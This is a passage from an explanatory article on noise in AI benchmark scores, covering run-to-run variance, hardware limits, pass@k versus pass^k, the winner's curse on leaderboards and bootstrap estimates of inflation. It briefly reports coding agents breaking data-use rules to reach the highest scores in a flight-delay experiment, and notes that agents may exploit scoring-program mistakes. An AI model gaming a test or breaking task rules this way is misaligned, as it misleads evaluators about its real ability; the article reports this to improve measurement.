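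Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), did not remove the noise. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how they group requests, and a tiny difference can change which token is most likely. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. The run that searched a single file put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other solved the task.

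Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to detect a real improvement 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. At the median noise level, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures cover only run-to-run noise on the same 500 tasks.

Scores vary much more from run to run on small tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random choices. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on AIME'24, which has 30 questions, and AMC'23, which has 40. A standard deviation of 15 points is hard to accept, because the maximum for 30 independent pass/fail questions is 9.1.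 The figure may instead describe the range between runs. In a later table, most models have a standard deviation between 3 and 7 points over ten runs on AIME'24. On MATH500, with three runs each, all but two are below 2 points.

Noise of this size can make an ineffective training method look successful. The OpenRS models are versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B with extra training, and their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and other tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on AIME'24, the three OpenRS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the original. None of the improvements was statistically significant.

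### Computers can change many results at once

A coding agent installs software and runs tests, so its score also depends on the computer it works on. In 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported an experiment with one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Anthropic tested the model under six settings for memory and processing power. The strictest stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended amount, and the loosest had no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

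Crashes account for only part of this. Raising the limit from its strictest setting to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score barely changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Raising it further cut errors by another 1.6 points and increased the score by almost 4. The model could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing a large collection of data-science packages before starting work. On 227 SWE-bench tasks with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

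A memory limit is one of an entry's settings, so changing it changes the true score. In that sense the 6 points aren't noise, but someone reading published scores without knowing the limits can't tell them apart from a difference between models. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. The same applies to scaffolds and prompts.

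Some disturbances change from run to run. If a model's servers are slow during one evaluation, many tasks may time out together. Anthropic noticed that scores varied with the time of day but did not measure by how much. Tian and colleagues found that the same agent's score on their 48 planning tasks could shift by up to 5 points between nights. They normally averaged four runs, which should reduce the standard error to about 1.2 points, so run-to-run luck is unlikely to explain a shift that large.

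Such disturbances break the assumption that tasks are independent. If each run shifts all of an entry's results up or down by a random amount with standard deviation $\tau$, the standard error becomes approximately

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \tau^2}.$$

For an entry at 80% on 500 tasks, a $\tau$ of 2 points raises the standard error from 1.8 to 2.7 points. With 5,000 tasks it would still be 2.1 points, because conditions on the day can shift the score of the whole run, however many tasks it includes. Averaging runs from different days reduces this error. Two equally accurate entries can therefore have different amounts of noise even on new pass/fail tasks, for example if one runs on dedicated machines and the other on a busy public service.

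Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared five computer clusters and found that one model's AIME'24 score differed by up to 8 points between them, even after averaging several runs. Part of that gap is probably luck. If each average covers ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five averages should differ by about 4 points even on identical machines.

### Graders, partial credit and training

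Many grading errors are the same every time, so they add no run-to-run noise. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken. A test that rejects every correct solution does so on every run. A grader that makes random mistakes, as a language model judge may, does add noise. If it reversed 5% of its verdicts at random, the entry that always solves the same 400 of 500 tasks would average 77%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs.

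Partial credit allows larger differences in noise between models, because the rule that equally accurate models are equally noisy applies only to pass/fail scoring. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, gives points for completing parts of a task. On one expense-claim task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three of its runs. When a task can be scored anywhere from 0 to 1, scores that average $p$ can have any variance from zero to $p(1-p)$. An entry that always gets exactly half the points has a standard error of zero, while one that gets full marks half the time and nothing otherwise has the same average but a standard error of 2.2 points on 500 tasks.

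In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. Each attempt received a continuous score, the chance that the program rates a delayed flight as riskier than a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agents never saw. They paired each of three agents with two models and ran each combination 52 times. The median run-to-run standard deviation was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they compared three runs of each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

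Training also adds variation, because the same recipe can produce models of different quality. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs that differed only in their random seed. Their scores differed by more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tested, though three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. A lucky run produces a model that really is better, so the gain is part of the model's true score and would persist on new tasks, but people who credit the recipe for it are misled. This variation also gives a developer with several variants a wider range of quality to choose from.

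### When is variability an advantage?

A model that fails on one attempt and succeeds on the next may be more useful than one that always fails. Two measures show how much a user could gain from extra attempts and how much consistency the user would give up. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an entry solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass^k is the share that it solves on every one of the $k$ attempts:

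$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average of } 1-(1-p_i)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \text{average of } p_i^k.$$

With one attempt, both equal the ordinary score. With four, they can rank two models in opposite ways.

| Model | One attempt | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 94% | 6% |

The second row follows from the chances of four failures in a row and four successes in a row, which are each 1 in 16. Qwen3.8-27B comes fairly close to this pattern in the study by Li and colleagues. It averaged 51.7% but solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts and 10.9% on every attempt.

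Models also differ greatly in consistency on accounting tasks. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, gave models 45 auditing tasks and eight attempts at each. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both averaged about 29%, but GLM-5.2 solved 16% of the tasks on all eight attempts, while Kimi K3 solved none that consistently. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 69%, but solved only 44% of the tasks on every attempt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues for evaluating reliability separately because more capable models aren't automatically more reliable. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, treats pass@3 as a sign of capability and pass^3 as a sign of reliability. Its pass^3 scores are one-third to one-half of its pass@3 scores.

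Randomness can improve a model's score on a single attempt. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero, using the same scaffold. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both of its temperature settings. Requiring every model to run with as little randomness as possible would therefore handicap some of them.

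But pass@k is useful only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt. A program that guesses at random on four-option questions scores 25% on one attempt and 68% on pass@4. Programmers with good automatic tests and mathematicians who check their proofs by computer can often use extra attempts. In the flight-delay task, keeping the best of three attempts that followed the rules raised the median score by 0.0081 over a single attempt, about three quarters of the run-to-run standard deviation.

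Ten of the 312 attempts broke the rules on using data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A user who kept the highest score without checking for violations would sometimes have chosen an attempt that broke the rules. On flights from a later year, the improved programs kept only a third of their advantage over the original.

Pass^k is more relevant to a company that lets an agent issue refunds or update insurance claims without review, because a correct second attempt doesn't undo a wrong payment on the first. It also suits tests of safeguards, which have to hold every time someone tries to get around them.

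None of this justifies publishing the luckiest of several complete runs. For the entry that solves each of 500 tasks with a chance of 0.8, the best of ten runs averages 82.7%. That is too high for a user with one attempt per task, who should expect 80%. A user who can make ten attempts and reliably check each answer could do much better than 82.7% and get close to the entry's pass@10, which is above 99.9% because the entry would almost certainly solve every task at least once.

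Pass@k with a large $k$ is often the appropriate measure for tests of dangerous capabilities. Someone trying to break into a computer system may be able to try repeatedly, can usually tell when an attempt has worked, and may need only one success. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, but an evaluator who runs it only ten times has a 90% chance of seeing no success. The score on one attempt matters more when failure sets the attacker back, for instance by raising an alarm or using up months of laboratory work.

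## When does the top place go to the more variable model instead of the better one?

A weaker model can be the most likely to top a leaderboard if its score is noisier than its rivals' and winning takes an unusually high score. If every score has normally distributed noise with the same variance, the highest scorer is still the best guess at the best model, even though its score is too high. Heavy-tailed noise can make very high scores almost worthless as evidence of ability, even when all entries are equally noisy.

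### How a weaker entry becomes the favourite

Suppose one entry has a true score of 71 with a standard error of 1, and another has a true score of 70 with a standard error of 3. If the noise is normal, the better entry has a 2% chance of scoring above 73, which is two standard errors above its true score. The weaker entry has a 16% chance, because 73 is only one standard error above its true score.

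The weaker entry doesn't have this advantage at every score. An entry's chance of exceeding a score $x$ depends on how many standard errors $x$ lies above its true score. Let the better entry have true score $\mu_A$ and standard error $s_A$, and the weaker one $\mu_B$ and $s_B$. Their chances are equal when $(x-\mu_A)/s_A = (x-\mu_B)/s_B$, which gives

$$x^* = \mu_A + s_A\,\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{s_B-s_A}.$$

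In this example $x^*$ is 71.5. The better entry is more likely to reach any given score below that, and the weaker entry is more likely to reach any given score above it.

If these are the only two entries, the better one wins 62% of the time. The difference between their scores averages one point in its favour, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+3^2}$, or 3.2 points. With two entries, as long as the noise is independent and symmetric, extra variability can bring the better one's chance of winning closer to 50% but not below it. The weaker one can become more likely to win than the better one only if there are other entries, which raise the score needed to win.

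| Entries of each kind | Expected best score among the weaker, noisier entries | Expected best score among the better, steadier entries | Chance that a weaker entry comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 38% |
| 2 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 51% |
| 5 | 73.5 | 72.2 | 73% |
| 10 | 74.6 | 72.5 | 88% |

As shown earlier, the expected best score of $N$ equal entries exceeds their true score by $e_N$ standard errors. The noisier entries therefore have the higher expected best score once

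$$(s_B - s_A)\,e_N > \mu_A - \mu_B.$$

Here $e_N$ must exceed 0.5, which it does when there are at least two entries of each kind. With equal numbers of both kinds, a very high score is evidence that an entry is one of the weaker ones. The probability that it is weaker is 31% at a score of 72, 60% at 73 and 93% at 74.

A single noisy entry can benefit too. Against nine of the better entries, it comes first about 21% of the time, while each of those nine does less than 9% of the time.

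*A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a similar result that the organisation theorist James March published in 1991. In March's model, firms draw their performance from normal distributions with different means and variances. As the number of competitors grows, the top performer is increasingly likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its mean. This also gives weak firms a reason to take risks.

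Standard errors on a benchmark rarely differ by a factor of three. In the earlier example of an entry on an unreliable public service, the standard error rose from 1.8 to 2.7 points. If the entries on such a service are also one point worse than their rivals, the noisier group has the higher expected best score only when each group has at least five entries.

### With equal noise, the highest scorer is still the best guess

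Suppose the true scores on a board follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and every observed score has the same standard error $s$. The covariance between true and observed scores is $\tau^2$, and the variance of the observed scores is $\tau^2+s^2$. For normal variables, the expected true score is a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two:

$$E[\text{true score} \mid x] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(x-m).$$

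The slope is between 0 and 1, so the expected true score is closer to the average than the observed score is. If $s$ equals $\tau$, an entry that scores 10 points above the average is probably only about 5 points better than average. But the slope is the same for every entry, so the ranking doesn't change.

The order is also safe if the true scores don't follow a normal distribution. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study how to choose the best of several answers with an imperfect grader, and their results apply to any choice based on noisy scores. For independent normal noise with standard error $s$, they show that

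$$\frac{d}{dx}\,E[\text{true score} \mid x] = \frac{\text{Var}(\text{true score} \mid x)}{s^2}.$$

A variance can't be negative, so a higher observed score never lowers the expected true score. The same has been proved for any log-concave noise, meaning noise whose log density never curves upwards. For any other noise, there is some mix of good and bad candidates for which a higher observed score can lower the expected true score.

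Pass/fail benchmarks have a similar guarantee. Compare two possible true scores, $p_1$ and a higher value $p_2$. Each additional pass multiplies the odds in favour of $p_2$ by

$$\frac{p_2\,(1-p_1)}{p_1\,(1-p_2)},$$

which is always greater than 1. More passes are therefore always better evidence of a high true score, although the standard error varies with the true score. If every entry makes one attempt at the same number of independent tasks, the benchmark inflates the winning score but doesn't favour variable entries.

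### How unequal noise can make a higher score less impressive

The guarantee for normal noise fails when the standard errors differ and readers don't know which scores are noisier. Suppose true skill is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for half the entries and 3 for the other half. The slope from the formula above is $1/(1+1) = 1/2$ for the steady entries and $1/(1+9) = 1/10$ for the noisy ones.

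A reader who sees only the score $x$ must also work out which kind of entry probably produced it. The scores of steady entries have a variance of 2 and those of noisy entries have a variance of 10. Dividing one normal density by the other gives the odds that the entry is noisy:

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{10}}\;e^{x^2/5}, \qquad E[\text{skill} \mid x] = (1-w)\,\frac{x}{2} + w\,\frac{x}{10}.$$

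Here $w$ is the probability that the entry is noisy.

| Score | Chance that the entry is noisy | Expected skill if steady | Expected skill if noisy | Expected skill overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 73% | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 92% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 6 | over 99% | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Expected skill peaks at 0.64 for a score of about 2.6, because most higher scores come from noisy entries. It starts to rise again at around 4.5, where nearly every entry is noisy and a higher score again indicates slightly more skill, but it doesn't return to 0.64 until about 6.4. About one entry in nine scores between 2.6 and 6.4, so the dip affects a substantial part of the leaderboard.

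A reader who trusts the ranking ends up, on average, with a much weaker model. The top scorer on a board of 20 entries of this kind has an expected skill of about 0.6, while the top scorer among only ten steady entries would have an expected skill of 1.09.

The dip requires very unequal noise. If the noisy entries have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 3, expected skill rises with every increase in score, though more slowly at high scores. The ranking can still mislead, because a noisy entry that scores 4 has an expected skill of 0.8, while a steady one that scores 2 has an expected skill of 1.0. Readers who know each standard error can avoid this by ranking the entries on expected skill, which is the idea behind shrinkage.

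The same calculation applies to Arena's top two entries on 18 November, which were four points apart. The leader's standard error was about 5.3 points and the runner-up's about 2.4. If the true scores of comparable models have a standard deviation of 20 points, the leader is the better guess for the stronger model unless the runner-up's score is more than 72 points above those models' average, which would be exceptional. If the standard deviation is only 10 points, the runner-up becomes the better guess once its score is 19 points above the average. The top two models could easily be that far ahead, so the answer depends on how much the true scores of leading models differ.

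### Selection in hiring and admissions

Economists have studied unequal noise in hiring since the 1970s, because employers often know less about candidates from some groups. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) analyse a selector who ranks candidates by estimated quality. Two groups have the same distribution of true quality, and the estimates are right on average for both but noisier for one. Candidates in that group may have more variable test results, or the selector may have less experience of people like them. Estimates for new models on Arena are similarly noisy, because these models have few votes.

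The noisier group has the higher acceptance rate when the selector accepts fewer than half of the candidates, because its scores are more spread out and more of them are very high. More of its scores are also very low, so its acceptance rate is the lower one when the selector accepts more than half. A leaderboard that rewards only first place is an extreme case of accepting few candidates.

In one of their examples, true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 in one group and 0.2 in the other. The noisier group makes up 40% of the candidates. The formulas give these results for a selector who accepts 10% of everyone:

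| Selection rule | Acceptance rate, noisier group | Acceptance rate, steadier group | Average true quality of those accepted, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 23% | 1% | 0.57 |
| Same acceptance rate for both groups | 10% | 10% | 1.25 |
| Highest expected quality, with the noise known | 0.1% | 17% | 1.47 |

Emelianov and colleagues prove that, in their model, requiring equal acceptance rates always improves the quality of those accepted unless the selector accepts exactly half. The selector needs to know which group each candidate belongs to, but not how noisy the estimates are. Accepting fewer candidates can also lower their average quality. In the same example, accepting the top 30% of scores gives an average quality of 0.76, compared with 0.57 for the top 10%.

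They also tested the idea on 384,977 results from a 2009 Indian university entrance exam. They treated the recorded marks as true quality and added artificial noise, usually more for women than for men. When the noise was much larger for women and the selector accepted few candidates, equal acceptance rates improved quality by up to about 30%. When the noise was similar for both groups, equal rates lowered quality by about 2%, because more men had very high marks in this dataset. Equal rates help only if the groups have similar true quality or the difference in noise is large enough to outweigh any gap.

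Candidates' reactions can change the result. In *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022), candidates choose how much effort to make, and the selector knows about the noise and allows for it. If quality is fixed and places are few, such a selector accepts fewer of the noisier candidates. But if candidates can choose their effort, the reward is large and effort is equally hard for everyone, the noisier group works harder and gains more than its share of places. If effort is easier for one group, that advantage determines who gets in, and the noise hardly matters.

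### When luck lasts

In all these examples, the winner is suspect because some entries are noisier than others. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability*, argue that exceptional success is often a sign of an unreliable process. *A normative theory of luck* explains that performance in their model depends on merit and on how strongly early luck reinforces itself. People differ more in this reinforcement than in merit, so the most successful tend to be those with the strongest reinforcement, and people just below them have higher expected merit.

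This pattern also appears in pop music. An analysis of 8,297 acts in the US Billboard charts from 1980 to 2008 found that acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak between about 40th and 45th place. Acts that peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects. Word of mouth can amplify a hit's early luck, but Arena's blind voting should prevent this kind of reinforcement in the votes themselves.

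Denrell, Liu and Le Mens show in *When More Selection Is Worse* (2017) that skill can decline among survivors even if everyone's luck has the same distribution. They simulated 50 firms, each equally likely to have a skill of 0 or 1. A firm's performance was its skill plus random luck. In each period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%.

In one version, a firm kept the same luck for as long as it survived. When luck was drawn from a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms among survivors kept rising. When it was drawn from a heavy-tailed t-distribution with one degree of freedom, the share rose at first, then fell back towards 50%, the share among new firms. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

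The explanation depends on who is just above the bar as it rises. When the bar is at $c$, an unskilled firm is about to fail if its luck is just above $c$, and a skilled firm is about to fail if its luck is just above $c-1$. Among the survivors, the rate of failure is the hazard function of the luck,

$$h(x) = \frac{f(x)}{1-F(x)},$$

where $f$ is the density and $1-F$ is the probability of luck above $x$. Unskilled firms fail at a rate of $h(c)$ and skilled firms at a rate of $h(c-1)$. For a normal distribution, $h$ always increases, so unskilled firms always fail faster. For a t-distribution, a log-normal or a Pareto, $h$ decreases at high values. The unskilled firms that remain have had such enormous luck that they are far above the bar, and skilled firms start to fail faster.

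If luck follows a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, 67% of firms with a performance above 1 are skilled, but only 53% of those above 10 are. If luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the figures are 76% and over 99.9%.

When Denrell and colleagues drew new luck for every firm in every period, the share of skilled firms rose throughout, even with heavy tails, because a firm had to pass a separate test each period. When luck lasts, surviving many periods shows only that the firm's single draw was high. The share of skilled survivors also never falls under a fixed pass mark, so the decline requires a bar that rises with the competition.

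Task-sampling noise favors models that happen to suit a benchmark's particular tasks, and that luck lasts until the tasks change. Testing the leaders on new tasks therefore separates them better than setting a higher threshold on the old ones.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Gui and colleagues examine a common way to improve a language model's output. The model writes $N$ answers to the same question, a second model called a reward model grades them, and the user gets the answer with the highest grade. More answers give the user a better chance of a very good one, but also give the grader more chances to make a large mistake. The average true quality of the chosen answer is

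$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du,$$

where $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of answers whose grade is at quantile $u$. As $N$ grows, the weight $Nu^{N-1}$ moves towards the very top. With 64 answers, nearly half of it lies above the 99th percentile, so a grader that is accurate on most answers can still choose badly.

Which model comes first depends on how common large errors are. A high grade can come from a good answer or from a large error in the answer's favour. Suppose half of the answers are right, and the grade is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus an independent error. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with grade $x$ is right are the error's density at $x-1$ divided by its density at $x$.

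| Grade | Right, with normal errors | Right, with Laplace errors | Right, with t-distributed errors (one degree of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 71% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

Suppose the errors have a scale of 1, and an answer's grade implies an error of 9 if the answer is right and 10 if it is wrong. Under a normal distribution, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that the answer is almost certainly right. Under a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, each extra unit of error is rarer by the same factor, so a higher grade adds no further evidence that the answer is right. With heavier tails, errors of 9 and 10 are almost equally likely, so the grade is little evidence either way.

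Gui and colleagues prove that the chosen answer's quality has three possible limits as the number of answers, $N$, increases, provided that true quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it and have regularly behaved tails. Quality approaches the best possible with normal errors, levels off above the average with Laplace errors, and falls back to the average with heavy-tailed errors, so in that last case a finite $N$ is best. With half of the answers right, the best $N$ was 5 for t-distributed errors with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five.

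Even normal errors can make the result worse than a random choice if they are largest for bad answers. Let the error's standard deviation be $\sigma(r)$ for an answer of true quality $r$. The log-likelihood of a grade $x$ is then

$$-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma(r)^2} + \frac{x\,r}{\sigma(r)^2} + \text{smaller terms}.$$

At very high grades, the first term dominates, and it depends on the size of the error but not directly on quality. The highest grades therefore go to the answers with the largest errors, as in the example with true scores of 70 and 71. In a simulation where errors were largest at low quality, the choice got worse at high $N$ in four of six settings, and in the worst setting it ended below random selection.

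Such failures were rare on real data. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five public sets of questions, with 32 answers to each question from each of four language models. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and question set, the eighth of answers graded highest were right less often than the average answer. All six involved MBPP+, a programming test. One reward model was most accurate when choosing between two answers and had lost 5.9 percentage points by the time it chose among 32. Three others did worse than random selection from the start and lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

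### From answers to models

The same mathematics applies to choosing an answer and choosing a model, because both involve picking the highest of several noisy scores. It fits especially well when a developer chooses among many variants of one model, because the variants resemble repeated draws from one source. Models from rival companies are less alike, and some of their scores may be noisier than others for reasons unrelated to quality.

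The heavy-tailed results apply less easily to leaderboards. A reward model grades one answer at a time, and nothing prevents a very large error. A benchmark score is a bounded average, so it has a very large error only if something disturbs many tasks at once, and an Arena score combines thousands of votes. Ordinary sampling noise is therefore unlikely to make first place meaningless, though unequal standard errors can still favour a weaker entry.

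Faults that affect a whole evaluation are a more plausible source of extreme scores. An agent may exploit a mistake in the scoring program, or a model may have seen the answers in training. Gui and colleagues prove that if even a tiny share of candidates have heavy-tailed errors, those candidates eventually fill the top of the ranking as the number of candidates grows. The rarer they are, the more candidates this takes. If one candidate in 1,000 has a faulty score, such faults will rarely affect a choice among ten candidates but will often affect a choice among several thousand. They also show that good results up to a given number of candidates can't rule out worse results with more.

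A few faulty scores can dominate the top of a leaderboard, as the rule-breaking attempts did in the flight-delay experiment. If each entry had a 1% chance of such a fault, a leaderboard with ten entries would have a 10% chance of including at least one faulty score, and one with 200 entries would have an 87% chance.

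## How large is the inflation on real leaderboards?

Even without faulty scores, luck adds about one percentage point to the top score of a typical AI benchmark. That is roughly the median of 14 estimates, ranging from 0.09 to 3.86 points, that Xu and colleagues published in November 2026. They based the estimates on the task results behind each leaderboard.

### How the estimate works

Xu and colleagues use a bootstrap, a method that treats the available data as if it were the whole population and draws new samples from it. Each entry's score on the full benchmark then plays the part of its true score, so the luck in every new sample is visible. For a benchmark with $n$ tasks, the procedure has six steps:

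1. Put the results in a table with one row per task and one column per entry. SWE-bench Verified had 500 rows and 173 columns in February 2026.
2. Draw $m$ rows at random, allowing repeats. Xu and colleagues set $m$ to $n^{0.9}$, rounded down, which is 268 for 500 tasks.
3. Rank all the entries again by their scores on the drawn tasks.
4. Take the new winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on all $n$ tasks.
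5. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
6. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{m/n}$, because scores on fewer tasks are noisier. For 268 of 500 tasks, the factor is 0.73.

The result is the amount to subtract from the top score. The same calculation gives adjustments for second place, third place and so on, so each adjustment applies to a rank rather than to a particular model. Drawing whole rows keeps every entry on the same tasks, so shared luck cancels as it does on the real leaderboard. The method needs no assumption about how strongly the entries' noise is correlated.

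The idea comes from *The Winner's Curse in Data-Driven Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper by three of the same researchers. That paper found a substantial winner's curse in marketing decisions, such as choosing the best version of a web page from a randomised test.

### Why the draws must be smaller than the benchmark

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks with replacement from the 500. It fails when entries are tied or nearly tied, which is also when inflation is largest. Suppose two entries have the same true score, but one got lucky and leads by 2 points. In the ordinary bootstrap, this lead counts as a real difference, so the lucky entry wins most of the draws without any new luck, and the estimate of inflation is too low.

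The shortfall is easy to calculate for $N$ equally good entries with independent normal noise and standard error $s$. An entry's score on the drawn tasks differs from its true score by the original noise, with variance $s^2$, plus the noise from drawing, with variance $s^2 n/m$. The winner has the largest sum of the two, which averages $e_N\,s\sqrt{1+n/m}$, where $e_N$ is the expected maximum from the table of equal entries. For normal variables, each part contributes to this sum in proportion to its variance. The method measures only the part from drawing. After the final multiplication by $\sqrt{m/n}$, its average estimate is

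$$\frac{e_N\,s}{\sqrt{1+m/n}}.$$

The correct value for the inflation is $e_N\,s$. The ordinary bootstrap draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains ($m=n$) and gives an estimate that is only 71% of this value. Drawing 268 of 500 tasks raises the estimate to 81%, and it approaches 100% as the draws get smaller.

Hall and Miller (2009) proved in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* that the ordinary bootstrap generally misjudges the uncertainty in a ranking with ties, no matter how much data there is. Using resamples of a smaller size $m$ solves this if $m$ grows with the data but becomes a negligible fraction of it. This can still fail when the gaps between true scores are about as large as the noise, as is common at the top of a leaderboard.

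Drawing fewer tasks makes real gaps look like ties. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two entries whose true scores are 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. The better one nearly always wins, so the real inflation is below 0.01 points, but their method subtracts 0.18 points when it draws 268 tasks and 0.82 when it draws 41.

The estimated inflation depends on the draw size $m$. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimate for first place is 1.12 points with draws of 268 tasks and 1.91 with draws of 12. Xu and colleagues tried six draw sizes on each of 14 benchmarks, and their default gave the lowest estimate on every one. In simulations, all six sizes were about equally accurate when entries were closely spaced, but larger draws were more accurate when entries were far apart.

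### Results for 14 benchmarks

The benchmarks come from five families. SWE-bench tests coding and Tau2-Bench tests customer service. LiveBench covers several skills, and AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench use a language model to judge answers. The snapshots date from August 2024 to April 2026.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjustment, in points | Entries in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
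| LiveBench, instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00% | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.21% | 2.20 | 5 |
| LiveBench, language | 140 | 81 | 69.81% | 1.90 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67% | 1.50 | 9 |
| LiveBench, coding | 128 | 81 | 86.72% | 1.11 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Bash-only | 500 | 41 | 76.80% | 1.09 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20% | 0.90 | 13 |
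| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.30% | 0.87 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 12 | 36.47% | 0.63 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83% | 0.53 | 3 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25% | 0.18 | 1 |
| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.56% | 0.12 | 1 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 0.09 | 2 |

The adjustment exceeds one point on seven benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it lowers the top score from 79.2% to 78.3%.

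Xu and colleagues report an adjustment of 0.90 points for SWE-bench Verified in their main results and 1.12 in an appendix. Both figures come from the same calculation, but two entries tied for the top score, and the main results give tied entries the average of the adjustments for the places they occupy. The adjustment for first place is 1.12, so the one for second place must be about 0.68, and their average is 0.90. The larger figure is the better estimate of how much luck a top score on this benchmark contains. With that figure, eight of the 14 adjustments exceed one point.

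The number of tasks explains much of the variation. The two benchmarks with 50 tasks have the largest adjustments, and the two with more than 800 have small ones. Xu and colleagues estimate that, with the same entries and the same kind of tasks, SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the inflation to half a point and about 63,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point.

Close rivals can matter even more. The pooled LiveBench set and SWE-bench Multilingual each have about 300 tasks, but the adjustment is 0.12 points for LiveBench and 1.50 for SWE-bench Multilingual. LiveBench's leader came first in 99% of the draws, while SWE-bench Multilingual's leader came first in only 45% and its runner-up in 34%.

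Scores near 100% leave less room for luck. Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom each have 114 tasks and seven entries, but a pass/fail score has a standard error of 3.4 points at Retail's top score and 1.2 at Telecom's. The adjustments for the two benchmarks differ by a factor of 12, and the difference in standard error accounts for a factor of about three. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from Telecom having a clear leader, which won 94% of the draws.

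The number of entries on a leaderboard has little effect on inflation by itself. SWE-bench Verified has four times as many entries as SWE-bench Bash-only, but the adjustments for first place are almost the same, at 1.12 and 1.09 points. If all 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified were equally good and had independent noise, the inflation would be nearly 5 points. The estimated inflation is less than a quarter of that because most entries are far behind the leaders and some of the luck cancels when entries are tested on the same tasks.

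### How many entries share the lead?

The draws also show how often each entry finishes in each position. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place entry in 26.4%. From these frequencies, Xu and colleagues give each entry a range of positions that excludes its best and worst 10% of finishes. For both leaders, the range is 1st to 6th.

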